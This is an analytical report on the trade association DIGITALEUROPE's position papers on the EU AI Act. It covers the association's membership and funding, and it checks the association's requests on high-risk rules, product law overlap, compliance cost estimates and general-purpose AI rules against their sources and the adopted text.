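# DIGITALEUROPE's position papers and statements on the EU AI Act

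## DIGITALEUROPE and the parts of the AI Act it writes about

DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association in Brussels that lobbies the European Union for companies that make digital technology or depend on it. Its members include Amazon, Siemens and Philips, along with national trade bodies such as techUK in the United Kingdom and Numeum in France.

The EU AI Act bans some uses of artificial intelligence in the EU, sets strict requirements for others and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024 and amended it in June 2026 through a law known as the AI omnibus. DIGITALEUROPE published papers on the original proposal, the negotiations that followed and the amendments.

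### Members, votes and money

In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE (2026) said it had 120 corporate members and 43 national associations, together representing more than 56,000 businesses. Almost all of those businesses belong to a national association and are not direct members of DIGITALEUROPE. Corporate membership has grown faster than association membership. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) counted 82 corporations and 39 national associations in an April brochure, and by October 2023 it had 105 and 41.

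The position paper *AI Act trilogues* (October 2023) ends with a list of DIGITALEUROPE's corporate members. The list includes Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which all develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own systems. The list also includes Siemens, Bosch and Philips, which put AI into factory equipment, car parts and medical scanners, as well as banks (ING, Santander), drug makers (Bayer, Roche) and chip designers (Nvidia, Arm). OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are not on the list.

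These companies need different things from the AI Act. Suppose Philips builds a diagnostic tool on a model from Google. Philips has to show that the tool is safe, but only Google knows how it trained the model. Philips therefore benefits if the law requires Google to hand over documentation, while Google benefits if most of the compliance work falls to whoever puts the model to a particular use. Overlap between the AI Act and medical device law also burdens Philips far more than Meta. Google and Microsoft sell finished AI systems too, so their interests partly overlap with those of companies like Philips, but the division still affects most of what the association asks for.

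Formally, no company can dominate DIGITALEUROPE. It is a non-profit association with a General Assembly of members, an Executive Board and a Director General, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who runs it from day to day (DIGITALEUROPE, 2024). Every corporate member has one vote and pays the same fee, whatever its size. Companies hold ten of the 20 board seats and national associations hold the rest. The current board, announced in July 2026, has Peter Weckesser of the French manufacturer Schneider Electric as president (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026). Siemens, Philips, SAP, Nokia and Ericsson have seats, and Cisco is the only American company with one. Representatives of Google and Intel left the board at the previous election, in June 2025 (DIGITALEUROPE, 2025).

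Membership fees pay for most of the work. DIGITALEUROPE's *Memorandum* (2025), which asked members to approve the 2026 budget, put expected income at €10.1 million:

| Source of income, 2026 budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| Membership fees | €7.45 million |
| External projects | €1.48 million |
| Sponsorship | €0.90 million |
| Policy-related projects | €0.14 million |
| Interest and other | €0.11 million |

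The association planned to spend €10.8 million, including €8.5 million on staff. It meant to cover the shortfall from past surpluses, reasoning that the right time to spend them was while the EU was putting its new digital laws into practice.

Full membership appears to cost roughly €55,000 a year, based on the €110,000 that DIGITALEUROPE set aside in its budget for two full memberships that might go unpaid. At that rate, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would together pay about €220,000 a year, or about 2% of the association's income. Sponsorship is extra, and the equal-fee rule does not apply to it.

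Members also vote on what the staff should work on. In the survey for 2026, which drew 138 responses, the EU's digital simplification package received 87 top-priority votes and AI Act implementation received 66. No other subject received more than 43.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that track corporate lobbying, nonetheless treat DIGITALEUROPE as part of the "Big Tech" lobby. DIGITALEUROPE rejects the label, saying that large technology companies are a small part of its membership and that its positions reflect the concerns of many industries. It is right about the numbers, since four companies cannot outvote 116 others, and European industrial and technology firms now fill most of the corporate seats on the board. But votes don't show who writes the first draft, and a company with a large policy staff in Brussels can send a specialist to every working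 group, while a mid-sized manufacturer probably cannot. DIGITALEUROPE's requests are a better guide to whose interests it represents, because readers can ask whose costs each one would cut.

The association's lobbying spending is harder to determine than its total budget. Organisations that lobby the EU declare their spending in a public database, the EU Transparency Register. Kroet's (2025) *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* covers an analysis of that data by the two campaign groups, which placed DIGITALEUROPE among the ten biggest spenders in the digital sector, with an increase of €1.2 million. The chart in AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* puts the top four at €7 million or more and the other six, including DIGITALEUROPE, between €2 million and €4.5 million. In a reply published in The Brussels Times'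 *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*, Bonefeld-Dahl attributed the growth to the digitalisation of European manufacturing, health care, finance and other industries.

The register gives only a rough guide to lobbying spending. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) explains that registration is voluntary, that organisations declare their spending in bands, and that the campaign groups suspect trade associations of reporting only a fraction of their lobbying spending. DIGITALEUROPE probably spends at least €2 million a year on lobbying, but less than the €9.5 million it expected to spend in total in 2025, because it also runs projects and large events.

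In the budget memorandum, DIGITALEUROPE counted delays to the high-risk AI rules among its "key wins" of 2025. This was premature because the delay was still only a proposal in December 2025. The association was also asking its members for money at the time, so the memorandum is weak evidence of who changed the Commission's mind, though it is good evidence of what the members value.

### How the AI Act works

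The Act mostly regulates AI according to its use. It bans some uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and these bans have applied since February 2025. High-risk AI systems are legal but must meet the Act's strictest requirements. Most of these requirements fall on the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, which the Act calls the provider. The provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, has lighter duties.

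One of the two ways a system can be classified as high-risk is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as credit scoring and hiring, including software that ranks job applicants. A provider can avoid this classification if its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially affect the decision, but it must document its assessment.

The other route to high-risk status is through product law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, machinery, toys, radio equipment and cars. Under the 2024 text, an AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product's own law requires an outside body to check it before sale. An AI tool that looks for tumours in scans would usually be high-risk under this rule.

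Annex I has two parts, and DIGITALEUROPE has spent much effort on the question of which products belong in which. For products in Section A the AI Act applies directly, on top of the product's own law. In 2024 medical devices, machinery and radio equipment were all there. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the high-risk requirements take effect only when the EU writes them into the product's own law. A manufacturer in Section A therefore answers to two sets of rules, and one in Section B mainly to the set it already knows. (Papers from before 2024 call this annex Annex II.)

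The Act sorts AI by use, but general-purpose models have no single use, so it gives them separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025. Providers must document their models and pass information to the companies that build on them, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. The Commission's AI Office supervises them.

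Technical standards provide the practical detail for high-risk systems. This method comes from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general approach to product safety, which DIGITALEUROPE (2021) described in its first paper on the proposal. Lawmakers write broad requirements, industry and other interested parties turn them into technical standards inside standardisation organisations, and companies design their products to match.

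For example, the Act requires the data behind a high-risk system to be sufficiently representative, but an engineer can learn very little from that wording about what to do. The Commission therefore asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, which might specify how to compare a dataset with the population that the system will affect, and what to record. The standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the system meets the requirements that the standard covers unless they can prove that it doesn't.

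The conformity assessment checks, before sale, that a system meets the law. Providers of most Annex III systems carry it out themselves. For many Annex I products, it is done by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. The provider then attaches the CE marking, which also appears on products such as toys and kettles. National market surveillance authorities can intervene after sale if something goes wrong.

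Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may show compliance in another way, but it must then work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" means and defend its interpretation. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a February paper on the amendments, calls standards the preferred route for most companies, especially small ones. Late standards are therefore a serious problem, since a duty can start to apply before any standard explains how to meet it. When standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission may adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, which DIGITALEUROPE has opposed since 2021.

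The method comes from earlier laws, most of which covered physical goods, and it fits AI imperfectly. Engineers can usually measure whether a machine is likely to injure someone. The AI Act extends the method to stand-alone software and to risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out in 2021 that such risks are more subjective and depend on the particular use.

### What the documents are and who stands behind them

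DIGITALEUROPE makes its requests in several kinds of document, and they are not equally good evidence of what its members think.

DIGITALEUROPE's own position papers carry the most detail. Staff write them through a process open to all members, and the association publishes them in its own name. A position paper therefore shows what the membership as a body was prepared to accept. It does not show that Bosch and Meta both wanted every paragraph, because the papers record no votes or dissent. DIGITALEUROPE writes that its 2025 recommendations reflect "broad industry consensus", but this is its description of its own process, which outsiders cannot check.

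A consultation response has similar backing but a narrower scope, because the Commission chooses the questions. If a response doesn't mention a subject, the reason may simply be that the Commission didn't ask about it.

A joint letter names its signatories, so it is the clearest evidence of who agreed. The text is usually short and general because every signatory has to accept all of it. In November 2023, DIGITALEUROPE and national digital associations issued a joint statement on foundation models, the term then common for general-purpose models. Many such associations are also DIGITALEUROPE members, so a long list of their names is weaker evidence of independent support than it appears.

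Press statements have the least backing from members. They appear quickly and usually quote the Director General or the president. Bonefeld-Dahl's July 2026 call for a lighter regulatory burden on AI matched the members' survey, but a press release is not proof that members approved its wording.

The table lists seven documents with their dates and subjects. Besides those already mentioned, it includes the June 2025 recommendations that the association built its later requests on, a paper on AI at work, and a second paper from February 2026 on the digital omnibus, the companion proposal on data, privacy and cybersecurity reporting.

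| Date | Document | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Initial findings on the proposed AI Act | Position paper | The Commission's original proposal |
| October 2023 | *AI Act trilogues* | Position paper | The final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission |
| November 2023 | Statement with national associations | Joint letter | Foundation models and general-purpose AI |
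| June 2025 | *Digital simplification package: Our AI recommendations* | Position paper | Simplification of the AI Act |
| October 2025 | *AI in the workplace* | Position paper | AI at work and training in AI skills |
| February 2026 | *AI omnibus* | Position paper | The proposal to amend the AI Act |
| February 2026 | *Digital omnibus* | Position paper | The companion proposal on other digital laws |

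## High-risk rules: which systems they cover, overlap with product law, and cost

In August 2021 DIGITALEUROPE called the proposed AI Act's focus on high-risk uses the right approach and supported a detailed list of them. It did not oppose strict rules for these uses, but it complained that the rules would cover too much ordinary software, that companies could not meet some of the requirements, that the Act overlapped with product law and that compliance would cost too much. Lawmakers had largely dealt with the first two complaints by 2024. The other two have become the association's main arguments for changing the high-risk rules.

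### The definition of AI and the quality of data

The Commission's proposal defined AI by listing techniques, including machine learning, logic-based systems, statistical methods, and search and optimisation. DIGITALEUROPE objected that this covered a lot of basic software. A company selling a tool for planning delivery routes, for instance, would have had to check whether the Act applied to a program nobody had thought of as AI. The association suggested covering only techniques that could pose a high risk, for example because they change over time. Small Business Standards (SBS, 2021), which represents small firms in standard-setting, had similar doubts, noting that experts disagreed about what AI is and which algorithms the definition would include.

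The broad definition mattered less than it might seem from these objections, because the strict duties depended on how a company used a system. The route planner would have faced almost no duties under either definition. Including simple statistics also made sense, because a bank can reject people unfairly with an old-fashioned scoring formula as easily as with a neural network, and DIGITALEUROPE's narrower definition might have excluded the formula.

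DIGITALEUROPE's request was more modest by October 2023, when it asked lawmakers to follow the definitions of AI used by the OECD and NIST (the US standards institute) and to keep the Council's references to autonomy and system-generated outputs. The adopted Act does roughly this. It has no list of techniques, and defines AI as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.

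The proposal required datasets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", which DIGITALEUROPE considered almost impossible. Whether data is representative depends on where the customer uses the system, and engineers had no recognised method for proving that a dataset was complete. Developers also sometimes deliberately train a system on flawed data so that it can handle the messy data it will meet in use. SBS also called the wording unrealistic. The adopted text requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

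### Which uses count as high-risk

DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint Statement* with its national associations (December 2022) recommended that member states, then settling the Council's position, set up regulatory sandboxes (programmes in which companies test products under an authority's supervision), let companies divide their duties by contract, avoid duplicating machinery and medical device law, and give each country one central contact point. DIGITALEUROPE did not propose a new test for high-risk systems until October 2023, when Parliament and the Council both wanted to exempt Annex III systems that posed little danger.

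The Council would have exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and Parliament those that posed no "significant risk". DIGITALEUROPE proposed to combine the two ideas, so that a system would be high-risk only if it met both of these conditions:

- it presents a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights; and
- it makes decisions autonomously, or directly informs them in a way that materially influences the decision and diminishes a person's autonomy in making it.

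The second condition would have given vendors of software that ranks job applicants a good argument for escaping the rules. Such software easily meets the first condition, because a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job. But the vendor could argue that the recruiter is free to ignore the ranking and so has lost no autonomy, even though a recruiter with 400 applications may never look below the top 20.

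Lawmakers also had to decide who would apply the test. Parliament wanted providers who thought their system was exempt to notify an authority, which would have had three months to object. DIGITALEUROPE warned of hundreds of notifications a month and delays of up to a year. It cited the assumption that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, but that figure is a poor guide to the workload, since the notifications would have come from providers who said their systems were not high-risk. The association instead wanted providers to write down their assessment and show it to authorities on request.

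Article 6(3) of the adopted Act, with the provisions around it, gave DIGITALEUROPE part of what it wanted:

| | DIGITALEUROPE, October 2023 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An Annex III system is high-risk only if it meets both conditions | An Annex III system is high-risk unless an exemption applies |
| Grounds for exemption | Failing either condition | No significant risk of harm, because the system does a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, checks past decisions for patterns or does preparatory work |
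| Profiling of individuals | No special rule | Always high-risk |
| Provider's duties when exempt | Document the assessment and show it on request | The same, plus registration in an EU database |

Removing the notification procedure was probably the most valuable change for DIGITALEUROPE's members, but the profiling rule is a real limit. Profiling means automated evaluation of personal traits, such as someone's likely performance at work, so the ranking software will normally stay high-risk however much freedom the recruiter has.

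DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) asked lawmakers to abolish registration as well, along with several other duties. The association argued that listing exempt systems in a database for high-risk ones causes confusion and extra work. But an authority can only ask to see an assessment if it knows the system exists. Without notification or registration, it would often learn of a wrongly exempted system only after someone complained.

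### Overlap with product law

The argument about overlap is easiest to follow through one machine. Suppose a company makes a factory press with a camera that uses machine learning to stop the press when a hand comes near. The camera is a safety component, and we can assume that machinery law requires an outside body to check it. The AI Act therefore treats it as high-risk. Under Section A of Annex I, where machinery stood in 2024, the manufacturer has to:

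1. assess the hazards of the press and prepare the technical file that machinery law requires;
2. meet the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and run a quality management system;
3. have a notified body check the AI requirements as part of the machinery assessment; and
4. monitor the camera after sale and report serious incidents under both laws.

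Under Section B, the manufacturer has to comply only with machinery law until the Commission adds AI requirements to the machinery rules. Even after that, the manufacturer still deals with inspectors who know presses.

"Double regulation" is a slightly unfair name for Section A, because the Act allows one technical file and one assessment to cover both the Act and the product law. DIGITALEUROPE acknowledged the single assessment in 2023 but said it would not work well in practice, because notified bodies that already checked products would need a new designation for AI, and companies might face different authorities with different rules on incidents, recalls and penalties. It also wanted a narrower test for product AI, making a system high-risk only if its output directly affected safety or materially influenced decisions about safety.

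Medical devices provide the best evidence for the complaint. DIGITALEUROPE cited an estimate from TEAM-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, that only about 20 of the 44 bodies planned to seek designation under the AI Act. If the other 24 do not seek it, their customers will have to find a new body for AI products or wait in a longer queue. The estimate reflects the bodies' plans in 2025. It does not show how much of the market the 20 bodies serve, and it does not cover machinery.

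DIGITALEUROPE's proposed remedy changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 Parliament suggested incorporating missing AI requirements into product laws, and DIGITALEUROPE worried that this would mean reopening the laws on medical devices, machinery, radio equipment and toys. It wanted existing notified bodies and authorities to apply the AI Act instead. By 2025 it wanted to put every Annex I product under the Section B approach, which works only if the product rules are updated. It tried to reconcile this with its earlier concern by asking the Commission to use delegated acts, implementing acts and technical specifications, which change the detailed rules without a full rewrite of each law. This answer is coherent, but it makes protection depend on the Commission completing a long series of technical updates.

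DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) repeated the request in March with the support of almost 50 trade associations, including MedTech Europe and the machine-tool makers' group CECIMO.

There are good reasons to refuse the request. DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to add AI requirements "when necessary" and never to go beyond the AI Act. This would limit how strict the requirements could be, but set no minimum or deadline. If the Commission did nothing for five years, the press would reach factories under general machinery rules, with no specific duty to show that the camera's training data included gloved hands or dark skin.

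Product laws also focus on physical safety. An AI tool that detects skin cancer may perform well on average but badly for patients with dark skin, which is a problem of discrimination as well as safety. The AI Act's data requirements address this directly. Separate updates to each product law might miss it in some sectors.

DIGITALEUROPE's claim that the burden falls hardest on makers of machinery and medical equipment is also doubtful. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI. Companies in regulated sectors such as health care seemed better placed to adapt than those in areas such as education, because they already knew how to document and certify products. But even experienced health care firms said that they struggled to fit the AI Act together with medical device law.

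Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the association's Director General, gave the most concrete example of harm in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. It concerns an unnamed manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals crossed the safety light barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at the AI Act's requirements.

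This is a loss if the camera worked. But a light barrier stops the machine for anything that crosses it, while the camera has to distinguish people from objects. A mistake by the barrier interrupts production, but someone could lose an arm if the camera gets it wrong. It seems reasonable to ask for testing and documentation before a camera replaces a barrier. One of the burdens Bonefeld-Dahl listed, the data protection impact assessment, comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so moving machinery to Section B would not remove it. She also argued that these sectors have seen no "red flags" so far, which is weak reassurance about safety functions that companies are only now introducing.

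### What compliance costs

DIGITALEUROPE's cost figures have grown. In 2022 it told member states that a company with 50 employees could pay "well over €300,000" to put one AI product on the market. In their March 2026 letter, DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories put the initial costs for a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) at €319,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. They also cited a higher initial estimate of €600,000, which they said would reduce SME profits by 30–40%.

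The €319,000 figure comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the research institute CEPS and two consultancies wrote under contract to the Commission. To estimate the cost of certification by a notified body, the researchers twice interviewed a health-software expert at Philips, a DIGITALEUROPE member. He described a hypothetical company with 100 employees that was launching one medical device. Six of the 11 respondents at a workshop thought his estimates were the most realistic.

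The researchers then scaled the estimates to smaller companies with a simple formula:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100)

In the estimates, half of most set-up, audit and documentation costs is fixed and the other half rises with staff numbers. Yearly upkeep is entirely fixed. For a company with 50 employees, the high estimate is therefore about €235,600 + (€165,800 × 0.5), or €318,500. The low estimate is €216,000, so "well over €300,000" describes the top of the range and somewhat overstates it.

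Much of the money goes on building a quality management system, the documented procedures by which a company designs, checks and corrects its products. Applying the study's formula to each item gives these high estimates for the first year of a 50-person company:

| Cost | No quality system yet | Quality system in place |
|---|---|---|
| Building or upgrading the quality system | €123,300 | €7,000 |
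| Audit of the quality system | €48,800 | €48,800 |
| Information security system and its audit | €46,900 | €46,900 |
| Product documentation and review | €28,100 | €28,100 |
| Yearly upkeep | €71,400 | €71,400 |
| **Total** | **€318,500** | **€202,200** |

The right-hand column applies to most of the companies in the March 2026 letter, which concerned makers of medical devices, machinery and other regulated products. Renda and colleagues reported that most established medical device companies already had a quality system. Even €202,200 may be too high an estimate for them. The researchers wrote that overseeing the system costs such companies nothing beyond their normal business, but still included €62,400 a year for it. Without that item, the range falls from €159,000–202,000 to roughly €97,000–140,000.

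The estimate could be too low for other reasons. It assumes that staff cost €32 an hour, which most of the workshop's experts considered unrealistic for AI specialists. It leaves out the cost of delayed sales and the cost of the engineering work needed to meet the Act's requirements, the second of which the researchers estimated separately. On the other hand, most Annex III providers assess their own systems and would not pay a notified body.

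The letter wrongly attributes the €319,000 to the Commission's own impact assessment. The figure comes from the outside study. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) quotes Commission staff explaining that the official assessment left out quality systems because most AI companies already had them. The letter's €150,000 a year is more than double the study's €71,400, and the €319,000 already includes the first year's €71,400.

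CEPS corrected a similar use of the study in 2021. Benjamin Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, also predicted a fall of almost 20% in AI investment and costs of up to €400,000 for an SME with a high-risk system. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) replied that a company would bear the full cost only if it had no quality system, and that Mueller had applied a 17% compliance cost to all AI spending, when it applied in full only to high-risk systems whose makers did not already meet any of the requirements. An EU official quoted by Tech Monitor added that the €400,000 was one expert's maximum for a company of 100 people. Renda and colleagues' own cost projections for the EU add up to about €4.4 billion between 2021 and 2025, a seventh of Mueller's total.

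Bonefeld-Dahl's 2026 article nevertheless seems to reuse Mueller's figures. Its headline gives €31 billion, and its text says that compliance costs could cut AI investment by 20%, both without a source. But it also puts the cost of the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, which would total only about half the headline figure over five years.

The €600,000 estimate has weaker support. Both the letter and the article cite the interview study by Kilian and colleagues, produced jointly by the German AI Association and the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm. The study's section on costs does not give that total. It reports that some AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, that one medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000, and that legal technology companies reported costs of €200,000–300,000 a year. Bonefeld-Dahl's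 notes list €300,000, €200,000 and €100,000, which add up to €600,000.

That sum combines answers from different firms in different industries, so it does not describe any actual company. It also mixes yearly costs with what appears to be a one-off cost, and the letter calls the total an initial cost. It probably counts staff twice as well, since the legal technology companies' yearly costs may well include salaries. Kilian and colleagues thought the separate amounts "might seem reasonable" for providers of high-risk systems, and worried more about companies that would follow the rules voluntarily.

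The profit figure has even less support. The letter's footnote does not explain it, and the cost section of the German study does not mention profits. If €600,000 equals 30–40% of a company's profits, the company makes a profit of €1.5–2 million a year. The same amount would be 6% of profits for a manufacturer making €10 million, and a start-up might have no profits at all.

Even so, a compliance bill of €100,000–200,000 is serious for a company with 50 employees, and DIGITALEUROPE could make a respectable argument with those numbers.

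### The sandboxing report

DIGITALEUROPE tried to collect its own evidence. *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023) describes interviews with nine start-ups and SMEs, which the research company Savanta conducted between March and April 2023, mostly with chief executives. DIGITALEUROPE chose the companies from nominees for its Future Unicorn Award, and one of them, the British chip designer Graphcore, appeared on DIGITALEUROPE's membership list that October.

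About two-thirds of the participants had only a basic knowledge of the proposal. Many did not know which risk category their products belonged to, and one had first assumed that its systems were not high-risk but later changed its mind. Half expected compliance to take 6–12 months, and others expected more than a year. All expected extra costs, but none could say how much, and the report concluded that nobody could yet calculate the full amount. The chief executive of the German AI company Aleph Alpha said that investors were pushing it to put the US market first.

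Many of the companies also thought the Act would improve the reputation of AI vendors, and some valued having one set of rules instead of 27 national ones. Those that expected to fall outside the high-risk category were fairly relaxed. DIGITALEUROPE deserves credit for publishing these answers and for describing the numbers as only indicative.

This exercise was hardly a sandbox, because no authority took part and nobody tested a product against the requirements. Interviews with nine companies are enough to show that capable companies found the draft confusing, but not how common the problems were or what compliance would cost. "Half" of the companies means four or five. In October 2023 DIGITALEUROPE nonetheless cited the exercise as showing that regulation needs more dialogue and testing with industry.

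In the same paper, DIGITALEUROPE asked for real sandboxes in every member state and a presumption of conformity for companies that completed one successfully. The adopted Act requires the sandboxes but does not include the presumption. Instead, a company that finishes a sandbox receives written proof, which authorities must take "positively into account". DIGITALEUROPE argued in 2025 that this was too little reward for the effort, and asked again for the full presumption.

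Giving sandbox certificates a presumption of conformity would probably attract more companies to sandboxes. But each certificate would rest on one national authority's judgement of one system, whereas a harmonised standard gives the same presumption to everyone who follows a published text. Authorities in the other 26 countries would have to accept that judgement unless they could prove it wrong, and companies could look for the most lenient sandbox. DIGITALEUROPE has itself warned since 2021 that national authorities may lack expertise and apply the Act unevenly, which is a good reason not to give their certificates so much weight yet.

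## Rules for general-purpose AI and the code of practice

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and by October 2023 both the Council and Parliament wanted to add such rules. The Council would have let the Commission apply high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, unless the developer explicitly excluded those uses. Parliament wanted every developer of a foundation model to manage risks, check its data and disclose its use of copyrighted material.

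DIGITALEUROPE thought both went too far. Its argument had four steps:

1. The risk of a model depends on its use. A model that answers questions for a shop's customers is less dangerous than the same model in a tool for medical diagnosis.
2. The developer cannot control everything that other companies build with the model.
3. The Act's full requirements should therefore fall on the company that puts the model to a high-risk use.
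4. The developer should help that company with documentation and information, and the two can settle the details by contract.

The association also complained, fairly, that the Commission's impact assessment had not covered general-purpose AI, so there was little data on what the rules would cost.

The third step is the weak point, because a developer can prevent some harms more easily than anyone else, even if it cannot prevent them all. DIGITALEUROPE partly conceded this when it called some risk management, data governance and cybersecurity "essential", provided that the rules stayed general and covered only risks within the developer's control.

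### The dispute of November 2023

Parliament and Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models only. Developers would have had to try to break a model's safeguards before release and accept outside audits afterwards. France, Germany and Italy rejected the proposal, and the talks stalled on 10 November. According to ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”*, the three governments signed a joint paper on 20 November calling for "mandatory self regulation" through codes of conduct.

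Three days later, DIGITALEUROPE and 32 of its national member associations published a joint statement supporting the move to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. They said the concept of "high-impact" models "cannot be measured and is not future proof".

The signatories pointed out that only 8% of European companies used AI, against an EU target of 75% by 2030, and warned against regulating young European developers "out of existence". They also repeated the €300,000 compliance estimate, which concerns high-risk products and doesn't indicate what a foundation model developer would pay. They did not repeat the October concession about risk management.

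Critics replied that some risks arise in the model itself. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (Social Europe, 2023) that models can absorb racism and other biases from their training data. Jascha Bareis added in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that such flaws spread to every application built on the model. Bareis also argued that the three governments' plan would move the costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies.

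Suppose a small company builds a hospital triage tool on a model that tends to understate women's symptoms. The company can test the tool and filter its answers, but it probably cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. If 500 companies use the same model, each has to find the same flaw. Other risks involve no downstream company, such as when someone asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack, and DIGITALEUROPE's four steps don't make anyone responsible for those.

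Bareis overstated the case by saying that the plan shifted *all* compliance costs downstream, because the triage company would have had high-risk duties under any version of the Act. A developer's tests also cannot show how a tool will work in a particular hospital, but this is a reason to give duties to both developers and downstream companies.

It is hard to say how much DIGITALEUROPE's support mattered. Vranken gave much of the credit for the French and German position to two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and neither was on the association's membership list.

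### What lawmakers adopted

The GPAI rules are in Chapter V of the Act, where "systemic risk" means large-scale risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities.

| | DIGITALEUROPE, late 2023 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most GPAI models | Share information with companies that use the model | The same, plus technical documentation for authorities and copyright duties |
| Most capable models | No separate category | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity |
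| Identifying those models | "Cannot be measured" | Presumption based on training compute, with other criteria available |
| Copyright | Rely on existing law | Copyright policy and public summary of training content |

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Engineers can estimate this with a simple formula:

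training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that model falls under the stricter rules.

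Developers can measure training compute, but it is not a measure of capability. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with less compute, and the signatories were right that a fixed threshold would become outdated. Lawmakers allowed for this by letting providers argue that their models lack high-impact capabilities, and by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold or change the threshold itself. In June 2025 DIGITALEUROPE took a milder view of compute, calling it a useful first filter for identifying GPAI models in general, but one that should not be used alone.

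DIGITALEUROPE argued in 2023 that existing copyright law was enough. EU law already lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder opts out. But a newspaper that opts out cannot easily tell whether a developer respected its choice, which is a good reason to require some disclosure. DIGITALEUROPE seems to have since accepted the Act's copyright duties. In 2025 it asked to exempt GPAI models already on the market from the new rules, but not from the copyright duties, which would apply to them from August 2027.

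### When a company modifies someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune models by training them further on their own data. The 2024 Act was unclear about when this makes them GPAI providers. DIGITALEUROPE said in June 2025 that the uncertainty was deterring investment, and asked for a rule that a company becomes a provider only if its changes are substantial *and* produce a new model with general-purpose capabilities.

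In the spring draft of its guidelines, the Commission presumed that a company was a provider if its modification took more than a third of 10²² FLOP, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. Under the final guidelines of July 2025, a company becomes a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

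For example, a machine maker that wants an assistant for its repair engineers might train the 70-billion-parameter model above on 10 billion tokens of manuals and repair reports. This would take 6 × 70 billion × 10 billion, or 4.2 × 10²¹, FLOP.

| Test | Threshold for the modification | Training data needed to reach it | Is the machine maker a GPAI provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 draft | 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 8 billion tokens | Presumed yes |
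| Final guidelines, original compute known | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 trillion tokens | No |
| Final guidelines, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 79 billion tokens | No |

Under the main test, the machine maker could use almost 500 times as much compute before becoming a provider. Even then, its duties would cover only its own changes.

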